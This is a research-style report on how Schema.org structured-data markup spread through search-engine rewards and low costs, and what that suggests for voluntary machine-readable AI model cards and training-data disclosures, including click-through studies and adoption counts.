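# Schema.org adoption as a model for voluntary machine-readable AI disclosure

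## Schema.org and AI disclosure documents: the basics

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages to software. The companies behind three search engines, Google, Bing and Yahoo, launched it in 2011, and website owners decide for themselves whether to use it. By 2024 it was on more than 45 million domains. (A domain is a registered web address such as example.com, counted once however many pages it has.)

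AI developers also publish descriptions of what they make, mostly as documents for people to read. A model card describes an AI model's purpose, performance, limits and training. A training-data disclosure is a public statement of what data a model was trained on and where that data came from. Schema.org is one precedent for how machine-readable versions of these documents might spread without a legal requirement.

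### Structured data, vocabulary and markup

Structured data is facts about a page or file written in a fixed format that software can read without interpreting prose. Suppose a shop's page says that 212 customers gave a kettle an average of 4.6 stars and that it costs 35 euros. A shopper understands this at once, but a program has to work out which number is the price. Companies used to write a custom extraction program for each site, and these programs broke whenever a site changed its layout, according to *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* by Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who worked on structured data at Google and Microsoft.

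Labels remove the guesswork, provided that everyone uses the same ones. A vocabulary is an agreed list of types (such as Product or Recipe) and properties (such as price or cookTime) for writing structured data. Markup is structured data embedded in a web page. For the kettle it could look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Two-litre steel kettle",
  "aggregateRating": {
    "@type": "AggregateRating",
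    "ratingValue": 4.6,
    "reviewCount": 212
  },
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": 35.00,
    "priceCurrency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-LD, short for JavaScript Object Notation for Linked Data. On a live page, the block sits inside a script element, where visitors don't see it, and has one more line at the top naming Schema.org as the vocabulary. Each line pairs a property with a value. Two of the values are objects with their own type and properties. This nesting lets software identify 35 as the price in an offer for this kettle and 4.6 as an average over 212 reviews.

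Two other formats, Microdata and RDFa, attach the same labels, such as "price", to the visible text of the page. Google accepts all three formats and recommends JSON-LD, which most site owners find easiest to maintain.

An ordinary search listing shows little more than a title, an address and a short extract. A rich result, which early sources call a rich snippet, also shows details taken from markup, such as stars or prices. For products, Google's guide for site owners, *Product snippet (Product, Review, Offer) structured data*, lists ratings, review information, price and availability as possible extras. So the 4.6, the 212 and the 35 euros could all appear under the link to the kettle. To be eligible, a page must have markup that gives the product's name and at least one of a review, an aggregate rating or an offer. Even then, the extras are not guaranteed to appear. Google's *Introduction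 to Product structured data* says that their display depends on the search feature and that they may change.

Google also tells site owners not to mark up information that visitors cannot see on the page, even if it is accurate. This matters for the comparison with AI because it means the kettle's markup only repeats, in a more structured form, what the shop has already chosen to show.

The shop in this example is the publisher, meaning whoever issues the structured data: a website owner or, for AI disclosure, a developer. The search engine is an intermediary, a service between publishers and their audience that reads structured data and acts on it. Model-hosting platforms can also be intermediaries for AI disclosure. A reward is a benefit the intermediary gives a publisher for supplying structured data, and a rich result is the standard example. Some publishers never decide to add markup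 because their publishing tool generates it automatically, which this report calls a software default. Guha and colleagues call support from third-party tools, including extensions for the website programs WordPress and Drupal, a key driver of adoption, so rewards are not the only possible explanation for Schema.org's spread.

### The founding of Schema.org

Google, Microsoft (which owns Bing) and Yahoo announced Schema.org on 2 June 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined that November. Yahoo, and then Google, had already been using markup to add details to search listings for a small number of subjects, eventually about ten, and a few hundred thousand sites soon took part. But each subject had its own vocabulary, and the search engines recommended different ones. Guha and colleagues write that most site owners responded to the confusion by adding no markup, and that those who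 did add it often got the format wrong. With a single vocabulary, a site owner could do the work once for every search engine. Google (2011) acknowledged in its launch announcement that markup takes time and effort, but said it could improve how a site appears in search results. The vocabulary grew from 297 types and 187 properties in the first version to 638 types and 965 properties four years later. Because publishers far outnumber the companies that read their markup, the designers left most of the complexity to the search engines, which had to clean up and reconcile what millions of sites supplied.

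### Model cards, datasheets and training-data disclosures

The AI documents began with a different worry. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and they had found it only after the systems were in use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Most of the nine researchers worked at Google. Their model card has nine sections:

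- model details, such as the developer, date, version, type and licence
- intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance
- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, which break the results down by the chosen factors
- ethical considerations
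- caveats and recommendations

The breakdown by factors is central to the proposal. A sample card for a program that detects smiles shows a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men the program labels as smiling are not. An overall accuracy figure would hide this. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for developers choosing or comparing models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

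From the start, the format has been much less strict about training data, its most sensitive field. Ideally a card would describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data, but according to the outline of the sections, this "may not be possible to provide in practice", since the data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In that case a developer should give basic facts about how different groups are represented. The second sample card, for a program that scores how toxic an online comment is, uses this exception. It lists its training data as proprietary and adds a general description of comments from online forums.

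A few months earlier, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for datasets. The idea came from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet answers questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether it contains confidential material, and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw. Datasheets are mainly for the dataset's creators and users, but also for policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data it contains.

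Gebru and colleagues did not want software to write datasheets. Answering the questions by hand should make creators think about what they are collecting, and perhaps change it, so the questions are worded to discourage a plain yes or no. They also say that datasheets do not replace schemas for classifying datasets. Schema.org is an awkward model for datasheets because software that filled them in by default might produce many more of them while defeating one of their main purposes.

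In their trials, an earlier version of the questions had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which product teams at technology companies tended to avoid answering. The researchers spread its questions among the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead.

Training-data disclosures have no single inventor. Examples include datasheets for training sets and the training-data sections of model cards. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a detailed official form. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish this summary, so it is not voluntary, but it illustrates what a disclosure can contain.

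The first part of the template identifies the provider and the model, and gives the size of the training data in very broad ranges. Text has only three ranges, the highest covering anything above 10 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model divides text). The second part lists the sources of the data: public datasets, private datasets, material the provider collected from websites, user data, synthetic data from other AI models, and anything else. The provider must list the top 10 percent of website domains by amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

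The intended readers include copyright holders, people whose personal data may be in the training set, companies building on the model, and researchers. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources. A provider that licenses data commercially from rightsholders need only say so and state whether the licences cover text, images or another kind of content.

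### A PDF model card and machine-readable fields

All these documents are mainly prose. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) points out that the question-and-answer format of model cards and data cards is hard for software to process and search. The European template also calls for a narrative, and the European Commission issues the template as PDF and Word files.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, combines the two approaches. According to its *Model Cards* documentation, a card is a text file with a block of labelled fields at the top. The site's software reads these fields, and the rest of the file is text for people to read.

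OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which is written in prose, describes two models that anyone can download. It gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and, in the section on pretraining, describes the training data as a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with a focus on science and technology subjects, coding and general knowledge. The table sets these two statements beside the corresponding Hugging Face fields. The third row pairs an invented sentence with a sample entry for a science test, GPQA Diamond, from Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation.

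| Fact | In a PDF | As machine-readable fields | What the platform can do with the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A sentence saying that the models are available under Apache 2.0 | `license: apache-2.0` | Display the licence and let users filter models by it |
| Training data | A sentence giving the rough size and subject matter of the dataset | `datasets:` followed by the name of each dataset | Link to the datasets and let users find other models trained on them |
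| Evaluation result | "The model scored 41.2 percent on GPQA Diamond." | `id: Idavidrein/gpqa`, `task_id: gpqa_diamond`, `value: 0.412` | Show the score on the model's page and add it to a public ranking |

The licence can be converted from one form to the other without losing information. The evaluation result is harder to convert because readers can't interpret a score without knowing the test, so Hugging Face requires the test's identifier along with the score. The date, the source and notes on how the test was run are optional, so two scores in the same ranking may come from tests run under different conditions, with no indication of this in either entry.

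The training data does not carry over at all, because the field takes the name of a dataset and OpenAI's sentence doesn't include one. By contrast, the header for CamemBERT, a French-language model, lists a dataset called OSCAR. According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, the platform's software reads three fields in that header and files the model as French, MIT-licensed and trained on OSCAR.

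Fixed fields probably matter less for the licence and the score now that a language model can read a PDF, although a fixed format still makes it easier to compare thousands of models without extraction errors. Better reading does not help with the training data, because the document does not contain that information.

### Advertising and exposure

Publishers used Schema.org mostly to advertise themselves. A kettle shop, for example, wants people to see its prices and star ratings, which are already on the page. If the ratings are bad, the shop can mark up only the prices, and the page still qualifies for a rich result.

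A developer loses little by disclosing a permissive licence or a high test score, and doing so may bring in users. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers would have a reason to publish model cards because the cards help people choose between models. But a card is also supposed to show which groups of people the model serves badly, and a training-data disclosure may name sources whose owners never gave permission. Revealing such facts puts the publisher at risk of legal, competitive or reputational loss. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could create legal risks for the organisation behind the dataset, including the accidental release of proprietary information. The risk from the European template is partly deliberate, since one of the template's stated aims is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

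It is unclear whether AI developers would publish model cards and training-data disclosures in a machine-readable format without a reward, or whether a reward like the one search engines offered for Schema.org markup would outweigh the risk of exposure. Schema.org markup presents facts that help sell a product, while AI disclosures can reveal facts that hurt the developer. Whether Schema.org can serve as a model despite this difference depends first on what persuaded website owners to add markup and how much they gained from it.

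## How search engines rewarded markup

### Structured data before 2011

Schema.org followed more than a decade of attempts to make web pages readable by software. Between 1997 and 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains web standards, developed RDF (Resource Description Framework) and related languages for defining vocabularies. RDF expresses facts as labelled links between things, such as a singer and her birthplace. Its supporters hoped that facts from many sites would join into one graph that any program could use. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, promoted this idea from 2001 as the semantic web. Ten years later progress was still slow. According to Technology Review's *Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Team Up to Advance Semantic Web* (2011), the technology existed, but website owners had little reason to add the markup.

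In linked data, a stricter version of the idea, publishers use a unique web identifier for every person, place or thing they describe. Libraries, governments and life scientists published a lot of data this way, often of high quality. But matching identifiers and following complex rules took a lot of work, which Guha and colleagues say kept linked data from spreading beyond fields that employ professional information managers.

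Some narrower formats did better. RSS carried news headlines to personalised home pages at Netscape and Yahoo. The vCard format and its web version, hCard, moved contact details between address books and email programs. hCard was one of the microformats, a family of simple formats that put labels into a page's ordinary code. According to Guha and colleagues, each of these formats had one widely used kind of application that consumed its data. RSS also benefited when blogging tools such as Blogger began producing feeds automatically, after which the number of feeds rose sharply. To spread across all subjects, structured data needed an application that covered them all, and search filled that role.

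Yahoo was first, launching SearchMonkey in 2008. The program used structured data to add details such as ratings and photos to search listings, at first only for users who installed small applications and later for everyone. A year after the launch, Yahoo claimed that people viewed 70 million of these listings a day and that SearchMonkey had driven a 413 percent increase in data in the RDFa format over eight months, according to eWeek's *Yahoo SearchMonkey Marks First Anniversary* (2009). But Yahoo had only about a fifth of the US search market, while Google had almost two-thirds.

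Google introduced rich snippets in May 2009, at first only for reviews and people. It accepted both microformats and RDFa but created its own vocabulary. The blog post *Google Search Engine Adds Support for RDFa, Or Do They?* (2009) complained that Google had ignored an existing review vocabulary and FOAF (Friend of a Friend), which describes people and was already used in millions of pieces of data. Hausenblas, a linked-data researcher, was more relaxed, writing on a mailing list that month that economics decides which vocabularies people use and that researchers should accept this.

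Rich snippets then spread quickly. Google's *Rich snippets* (2010) reported that the number of US searches showing them had more than doubled in a year and the number worldwide had quadrupled. It added that writing the markup correctly could "still be a major challenge". By June 2011 Google was showing them more than ten times as often as at the start. These figures measure how often rich snippets appeared, not how many publishers used markup, and Google was extending the feature to more sites and subjects at the same time, so they probably overstate how fast site owners took up markup.

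*Who benefits from schema.org?*, an essay on a content-strategy blog, disputes the founders' account that confusion between vocabularies kept most site owners from adding markup. It argues that publishers were sensibly waiting to see what they would gain, and that the complaints about competing standards came mainly from the search engines. The spread of recipe markup partly supports this argument. Bradley (2011), in *What Schema.org Means for SEO and Beyond*, noted that recipe markup was already widespread under the older vocabularies. Google showed rich snippets fairly consistently for recipes but erratically for products. So confusion did not stop publishers who could see a benefit, though it probably made markup harder for everyone else. Schema.org reduced that difficulty and extended the possible reward to more subjects and to Bing. It is unclear from this history alone which change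 mattered more.

### From markup to a rich result

For the kettle shop, the process on Google has five steps:

1. The shop adds markup to the kettle's page. Google's Rich Results Test, a free tool, checks the code and can sometimes preview the listing.
2. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search engine, fetches the page and reads the markup. This fails if the shop's settings block the crawler.
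3. Google checks the markup against its requirements for that kind of rich result. An item that lacks a required property is ineligible. Google also has policies on content, such as a rule that the markup must match what visitors see.
4. Google decides whether to show the stars and price when the page comes up in a search.
5. People see the fuller listing and may click on it.

Google, not Schema.org, sets the conditions in the third step. Google tells site owners to treat its documentation as definitive for its search engine. That documentation covers only around 30 of Schema.org's more than 800 types, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. A publisher who uses any other type cannot expect a rich result from Google, though another service may read the markup.

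Even perfect markup may not change how a page appears in search results. Google said in *Introducing Rich Snippets* (2009) that markup did not guarantee a rich snippet, and it repeated the warning a decade later (Google, 2019). In 2011 Bradley found a product page that had a rich snippet in Google's shopping results but a plain listing in its web results, although the markup was the same. Publishers therefore have to add markup without knowing whether it will earn them a rich snippet.

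The reward is also indirect. Google does not pay for markup, and its *General structured data guidelines* treat rich results separately from rankings, so a page that loses its rich results for breaking the rules keeps its place in the rankings. Some early observers expected markup to improve a site's position, as the Technology Review article suggested it could. Without a higher ranking, a publisher can gain only if the extra details persuade more people to click. Bradley pointed out that the details might instead reduce clicks, because someone who finds the answer on the results page has less reason to visit the site.

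### The effect on clicks

Before launching rich snippets, Google ran experiments and said that people were more likely to click when they saw useful information from the page, but it gave no figures. Most of the numbers it has published since come from companies that added markup. Google reports that the film-review site Rotten Tomatoes added markup to 100,000 pages and measured a click-through rate (the share of people who see a listing and click on it) 25 percent higher than on pages without it. Nestlé measured a rate 82 percent higher for pages that appeared as rich results than for pages that did not. The Food Network had 35 percent more visits after adding markup to most of its pages. Google's *Enriching Search Results Through Structured Data* (2019) reports that the usual yearly growth in search traffic doubled at the ticket seller Eventbrite, and that search traffic rose by 115 percent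 at the job site Jobrapido.

None of these figures isolates the effect of markup. Rotten Tomatoes and Nestlé compared different pages, and the pages with markup or rich results may have been more appealing anyway. Before-and-after figures also reflect anything else that changed in the same period. For example, the streaming service Vidio nearly doubled its clicks from video searches after adding markup, but Search Engine Journal notes that Vidio also fixed problems with how Google indexed its videos. Google also chose which companies to feature and had no reason to include unsuccessful cases.

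The same doubts apply to Yahoo's claim, which Ha reported for the technology site VentureBeat, that SearchMonkey raised click-through rates by 15 percent for LinkedIn, Yelp and Yahoo's own local listings. They also apply to larger samples. Search Engine Journal's *Google SERP Study* describes the marketing company Milestone's analysis of 4.5 million searches, in which people clicked on rich results 58 percent of the time and on other results 41 percent of the time. Milestone did not choose at random which listings were rich, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the pages.

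Experiments with mocked-up results pages avoid this problem, because researchers can show the same listing with and without the extras. Marcos, Gavin and Arapakis (2015), in *Effect of Snippets on User Experience in Web Search*, did so with 213 people. In their first study, 60 people did ten search tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and another 110 did the tasks online. Each results page had one rich snippet or none. A snippet's position affected attention far more than its richness did. A median of about 3 seconds passed before people looked at a plain result near the top of the page, compared with almost 16 seconds for one further down. Rich snippets tended to attract earlier and longer looks than plain ones in the same position, but very few of the differences were statistically significant.

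Clicks followed much the same pattern. For four of the five kinds of snippet, including reviews, the rich and plain versions got similar numbers. The exception was a snippet with a recommendation from a well-known person on Google Plus, then Google's social network. It got eight clicks, while the plain version got two. In a follow-up with 43 people, only a snippet with a map and address got significantly more clicks than its plain version. Most participants said they had noticed the rich snippet but that its pictures or stars had not influenced them. However, the samples were small and could easily have missed a gain of 10 or 20 percent, which would matter a great deal to a shop.

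Marketing companies have found larger effects with similar methods. CXL, which trains marketers, worked with the windscreen-repair group Belron and asked people to choose a repair company from a results page. Review stars on the first unpaid result raised clicks on it by 35 percent in one market and 13 percent in another, in surveys with about 500 participants. But CXL told participants to use only the information on the results page, which probably made the stars matter more than they would in an ordinary search. *Study*, Safran's article on tests by the research firm Blue Nile, reports that a plain listing in second place took 35 percent of clicks. With stars, an author's photo or a map, it took 61 percent, more than the 48 percent for a plain listing in first place. Blue Nile, which Safran founded, advises marketers to pursue rich results.

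The best evidence comes from tests on live websites. SearchPilot, a company that sells such tests, divides a site's pages into two groups and changes only one. It then compares the changed pages' search traffic with a forecast, using the unchanged pages to rule out other causes, such as the season or a change at Google. Potter's *SEO test* (2020) summarises the company's tests of FAQ markup, which displays frequently asked questions under a listing, and Potter's *Impact on SEO performance of price and review schema* (2021) covers two tests at one online shop. Haugen's *Does adding article schema to blog article pages help improve organic traffic?* (2023) and Spinrad's *Does Vehicle Listing Schema Improve Search Visibility?* (2025) found no clear effect.

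| Change to the pages | Effect on traffic from search | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Added reviews and review markup to a shop's product pages | About +20% | Potter |
| Added the same reviews, with both review and price markup | No detectable change | Potter |
| Added FAQ markup, on various sites | Positive in 67% of tests, typically by 4–15% | Potter |
| Removed review and price markup so that FAQ results would appear | −5% | Potter |
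| Added article markup to blog articles | No detectable change after 20 days | Haugen |
| Added vehicle markup to a dealer's listings | +1.7% (95% interval: −1.3% to +4.9%) | Spinrad |

The shop's 20 percent gain covers both the reviews on the page and the stars in the listing, because the shop had not displayed its reviews before. However, the first test made the same visible change and found no gain. Potter attributes this to the shop's price, which looked poor beside its competitors' because of differences in bundling and minimum orders. The shop did better when it left the price out of its markup but kept it on the page. Search engines rewarded this publisher for disclosing selectively, which is a discouraging precedent for AI documents meant partly to record a model's weaknesses.

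The two null results probably have a simpler cause. Article markup may seldom alter a listing, and the dealer sold vehicles other than cars, so properties such as mileage and number of doors did not apply. Markup seems to help when it shows searchers something persuasive, and to do little otherwise. A gain of 5 to 20 percent from stars on product pages is plausible. It could be lower, because SearchPilot advertises its case studies as its most surprising results, so they are not a random sample.

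Markup can evidently spread because publishers expect a reward, even where nobody can measure one. Before the vehicle results came out, SearchPilot polled its followers on social media, and 80 percent expected the markup to increase traffic. The company in Haugen's test kept its article markup after the null result because marketers consider it good practice and it might help later.

### Lower costs for publishers

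Markup that is easy to add can be worthwhile even for a modest, uncertain gain, and Schema.org's designers worked hard to make it easy. The shared vocabulary was particularly useful for reaching Bing, which Bradley noted had not previously acknowledged any support for microformats or RDFa. By 2015 Pinterest also used the markup to add details to saved recipes and products, and Google used it in emails to create reminders of restaurant bookings and flights.

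The designers also tried to simplify the code. At launch they recommended only Microdata, which they had tested on site owners, because Google thought a single format would be easier to explain. They later decided that different publishing tools suited different formats, and accepted RDFa and JSON-LD as well. JSON-LD works well for an events company whose listings appear inside other people's websites, because the company can include the markup with each listing.

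Schema.org saved publishers even more work by not requiring shared identifiers for every person, place and thing they mentioned. Under the linked-data approach, a page about the singer Tori Amos would need agreed identifiers for her, her songs and the town of Newton, North Carolina. The web has hundreds of millions of such things, and a large site might mention hundreds of thousands. Schema.org requires standard terms only for the vocabulary itself, such as "musician" or "date of birth". There are a few thousand of these terms, and Guha and colleagues estimate that any one site needs a few dozen at most. The site describes the singer as fully as it can, and the search engine works out whether another site is describing the same person. Publishers can make her identity clear by linking to a Wikipedia page, but few do.

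Guha and colleagues learned from the project that "No one reads long specifications." Most developers copy an example and edit it, so the documentation resembles a set of recipes. New parts of the vocabulary start with just enough detail for a search engine or other service to build something useful, and grow when publishers and services ask for more. When the services that read the data offered strong incentives, a new term could go from no use to millions of sites within months.

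Despite these savings, people who had spent years on RDF saw Schema.org as a step backwards. Creative Bloq, a design magazine, quoted one critic who called it the worst development in open standards since the 1990s. Google replied that site owners had found it hard to choose between the many existing standards. Control was also a concern. *Who benefits from schema.org?* observes that the steering group has no publishers on it, and that proposals for new terms depend heavily on whether a search engine is likely to use them. Google later stopped accepting an older vocabulary it had once backed, so publishers using it had to redo their markup to keep their rich results.

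### False markup and Google's response

If star ratings attract clicks and markup is easy to add, a site can profit by inventing ratings. Google said when it launched rich snippets that it would watch for abuse. Two years later, Bradley predicted that Schema.org would bring more of it, and suggested that Google seemed to trust recipe markup because few people would bother to label something as a recipe unless it was one. Ratings are more tempting to fake, since almost any business would like five stars.

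Google's guidelines prohibit fake reviews, misleading markup, and markup for content that visitors can't see. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017), the most obvious breach of the visibility rule is review markup on a page that shows no reviews. These rules are harder to enforce than the technical ones because software can detect a missing rating but can't easily tell whether a rating came from a real customer. Google acknowledges that automated tools are poor at testing for quality.

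When a page violates Google's structured data rules, Google's staff can review the site and apply a penalty called a manual action. The page then loses its eligibility for rich results but keeps its ranking. This looks like a weak deterrent, because a shop caught inventing reviews goes back to the plain listing it would have had without them. The penalty deters only publishers who value their rich results and think they might get caught.

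In September 2019, Google announced that it would show review stars for only 17 types of content and their subtypes, including books, recipes, products and software (Google, 2019). It would also stop showing stars for "self-serving" reviews, meaning reviews of a business or organisation on its own website. This rule included reviews displayed through another company's widget. Sites that collect reviews of other businesses kept their stars.

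Google based this rule on who controlled the reviews because it had found honesty hard to judge, and control is much easier to check. Honest businesses therefore lost their stars along with dishonest ones. Google ignored any markup that sites left in place but did not punish them for it. A similar rule for AI disclosure would exclude every test score that a developer reports in its own model card and accept scores only from outside evaluators.

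The effect on search results was immediate. *Google Review Stars Drop by 14%* (Dr-Pete, 2019) used data from Moz, a marketing-software company that checks the first page of results for 10,000 searches every day. The number of those pages with review stars fell by 13.8 percent in two days. Finance and real estate each lost 46 percent, although those figures are based on only about 500 searches per industry. A second tracking service, RankRanger, found that the share of results pages with review stars fell from 42.5 to 37.3 percent, according to *Data Shows A 4-5 Point Drop In Review Rich Results In Google* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019).

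Some sites soon found a way around the rule. Google still allowed a company to mark up reviews of products it sold, including its own. Within ten days, the marketing agency Brainlabs confirmed in *What Google's star rating rich snippet changes mean for you* (2019) that a site could relabel its existing ratings as product ratings. The agency had expected that Google probably couldn't tell the difference.

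Google also had an interest in the outcome, because the change exempted its own business listings, which carry customer reviews. Miriam Ellis, a local search specialist whom Dr-Pete interviewed, agreed that Google was right to act against review spam but pointed out that its own reviews were full of spam too. She added that any clicks businesses lost along with their stars could go to Google instead.

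## How many sites and firms used Schema.org

Estimates of how many publishers used Schema.org vary widely. In an August 2016 survey, only 17 percent of marketing firms said they used it, but in 2015 Guha and colleagues found its markup on almost a third of web pages. Both figures can be right, because the survey relied on marketers' own reports, while the 2015 study used software to detect markup on pages.

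### The 17 percent survey

Microsoft and Catalyst, a search-marketing agency, commissioned the survey from Forrester Consulting. According to Bizibl's *Prioritise Search to Boost Marketing ROI*, which reprints part of Forrester's white paper, the respondents were 300 US marketing agencies and companies that advertise to consumers. Microsoft says their marketing budgets were at least $8 million.

The 17 percent figure appears in secondary reports, which do not give the wording of the survey question. One of these, Botify's *The Era Of Structured Data is Upon Us!*, says 17 percent of marketers "had implemented Schema.org markup" as of March 2017, but that is when the white paper came out, about seven months after the survey. Without the wording, it is hard to know what a yes meant. An agency that had added markup for one client out of fifty could have given the same answer as a retailer with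 markup on every product page.

Forrester's 17 percent amounts to 51 of 300 firms. If Forrester had picked the firms at random, the true figure would probably lie between 13 and 21 percent, so chance alone does not explain the gap between the survey and the web measurements. The choice of respondents matters more, because companies with $8 million marketing budgets run a tiny part of the web and their answers cannot be extended to small shops, clubs or bloggers. Some respondents may also have had markup that their software added by default without their knowledge.

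Forrester grouped schema markup with other advanced search tactics, such as local inventory ads, and found relatively low adoption of these tactics. It suggested that marketers might not know about them. Didit (2017), a marketing agency, repeated this explanation in its summary of the white paper. However, some firms may have known about markup and decided that the gain was too small or too hard to measure. If adoption was low because firms did not know about markup, it would not show that the reward for using it was weak.

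Both sponsors had a commercial interest in the finding, since Microsoft sells advertising on Bing and Catalyst sells search marketing. In MediaPost's *Study Identifies Gaping Hole In Media-Buying Practices*, Microsoft's head of search sales for North America urged companies to plan their search budgets earlier, and a Catalyst executive wanted search teams involved from the start. The white paper presented low adoption as a large opportunity for most marketers. There is no sign that the sponsors distorted the number, but they had good reason to publicise one that made search look neglected.

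A more recent survey is also hard to interpret. McCormick (2025), in *The New Rules Of Search*, reports research by the marketing agency NP Digital on how marketers are adapting to searches that end without a click. Fifty-four percent were using schema markup. This could mean 54 percent of all the marketers, or 54 percent of the 43 percent who said they were changing their strategies, which would be only 23 percent of the total. We therefore can't conclude from this survey that uptake among firms has tripled since 2016.

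### Measurements of web pages

A crawler can check for markup directly instead of relying on what marketers know or remember, but its results depend on which pages it visits and which formats it counts.

Guha and colleagues took their sample partly from Google's index. The share of pages with Schema.org markup had risen from 22 percent a year earlier, and they estimated that at least 12 million sites used it. They separately counted two alternatives, microformats and Open Graph (a small vocabulary that controls how a link looks when shared on a social network). Each appeared on roughly as many sites as Schema.org, but on fewer than half as many pages.

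The Web Almanac, a volunteer-written survey of web technology, gives more recent figures in its chapters *Structured data* (2024) and *SEO* (2025). W3Techs, a company that tracks which technologies websites use, publishes another count in *Usage of JSON-LD as structured data format*.

| Year | Share with markup | Unit and sample | Formats other than Schema.org | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 31.3% | 10 billion pages from Google's index and a public crawl | Excluded | Guha and colleagues |
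| 2024 | 41% (JSON-LD only) | Pages of sites that Chrome users visit | Almost none | Web Almanac |
| 2025 | 50% (any structured data) | Home pages of sites that Chrome users visit | Included, but evidently not Open Graph | Web Almanac |
| 2026 | 55.0% (JSON-LD only) | Websites in W3Techs' survey | Probably almost none | W3Techs |

Open Graph can distort these comparisons badly. In 2024 the Web Almanac found RDFa, which can carry Schema.org, on 66 percent of pages. Most of that was Open Graph, which alone was on 64 percent, so the RDFa figure does not show that a majority of pages used Schema.org. The 50 percent figure for 2025 is too low to include Open Graph, although both Web Almanac chapters use the term "structured data".

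JSON-LD is a much better guide to Schema.org use. Almost 21 million of the JSON-LD blocks in the 2024 data named Schema.org as their vocabulary, while the next most common vocabulary had fewer than 12,000. In 2025, 43 percent of home pages had JSON-LD. That figure is somewhat too low for Schema.org, because other sites use it only in Microdata. Structured data of any kind was on 50 percent of home pages, so the share with Schema.org was probably between 43 and 50 percent.

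The Web Almanac's sample also favours sites that people use. Its data come from monthly tests of more than 16 million websites (Web Almanac, 2025). These are drawn from a Google dataset of sites that Chrome users visit, so abandoned sites drop out. That dataset contained 18.1 million origins in July 2025, according to *The 202507 dataset is live* (Pollard, 2025). An origin is narrower than a domain, so a company's shop at shop.example.com and its blog at blog.example.com count as two origins.

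The crawl takes only a home page and a sample of inner pages from each site, so a shop with a million products counts for little more than a café with five pages. The Web Almanac's share of pages is therefore close to a share of sites, but in Guha and colleagues' sample a large site could contribute many pages.

### The Web Data Commons series

The longest public series comes from Web Data Commons, a project at the University of Mannheim. In most years from 2010 to 2024, it extracted structured data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *The Web Data Commons Schema.org Data Set Series* (Brinkmann, Primpeli and Bizer, 2023) counts only domains with Schema.org markup. The number rose from about 400,000 in 2013 to 12.8 million in 2022.

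Part of that rise came from a larger crawl, which covered about 13 million domains in 2013 and 34 million in 2022. The number of domains with Schema.org grew 32-fold, but their share of the crawl grew only 12-fold, from 3.1 to 37.9 percent. Adoption had not stalled since Guha and colleagues estimated 12 million sites seven years earlier, even though the 2022 count was only 12.8 million. Their estimate was extrapolated from a sample that included Google's index, while Web Data Commons counted only the domains in its crawl.

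The project's yearly announcements use a broader measure that includes microformats and other vocabularies. The table uses data from Primpeli (2019) for 2018; Primpeli (2022) for 2021; the University of Mannheim's *WebDataCommons releases 86.4 billion quads Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD, RDFa, and Microformat data* for 2022; Brinkmann and Bizer's *RDFa, Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD, and Microformats Data Sets* for 2023; and Brinkmann (2025) for 2010 and 2024.

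| Year of crawl | Pages with any structured data | Domains with any structured data | Number of domains with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.7% | – | – |
| 2018 | 37.1% | 29.3% | 9.6 million |
| 2021 | 47.4% | 41.2% | 14.6 million |
| 2022 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 14.2 million |
| 2023 | 50.6% | 42.9% | 15 million |
| 2024 | 51.3% | 44.1% | 16.5 million |

The 2010 figure predates Schema.org, so it covers only older formats. By 2022 Schema.org was on about 90 percent of the domains that had any structured data. If that ratio still held in 2024, about 40 percent of the domains in the crawl had Schema.org markup. These figures seem to omit most Open Graph markup, since the project found RDFa on only about 400,000 domains in 2024.

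The share of domains with markup rose by 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2021 but by only 3 points over the next three years. Small year-to-year changes mean little because each crawl covers a different set of sites. The share of pages with markup has always been higher than the share of domains, which suggests that larger sites are more likely to use it. But the gap has narrowed in relative terms, so smaller sites may be catching up.

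In 2024, Web Data Commons found JSON-LD on 11.5 million domains, or 31 percent of its crawl, while the Web Almanac found it on 41 percent of pages. The gap is more likely due to the choice of sites than to crawl depth, because the Web Almanac leaves out sites that hardly anyone visits, which are less likely to have markup. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute differences between the two projects mainly to depth, since Common Crawl takes several pages from each site and the Web Almanac's crawl then took only the front page. But deeper crawling should find more markup, and Web Data Commons, which uses Common Crawl, found a smaller share.

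All these counts treat a domain with one marked-up page the same as a domain with thousands. The markup has become more detailed. On pages with JSON-LD, the average number of separate statements, such as a product's price or a shop's telephone number, rose from 10 in 2015 to 57 in 2024. Some markup is also inaccurate. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study of a Google crawl in which 61 percent of the hosts that labelled something as a dataset were not describing one.

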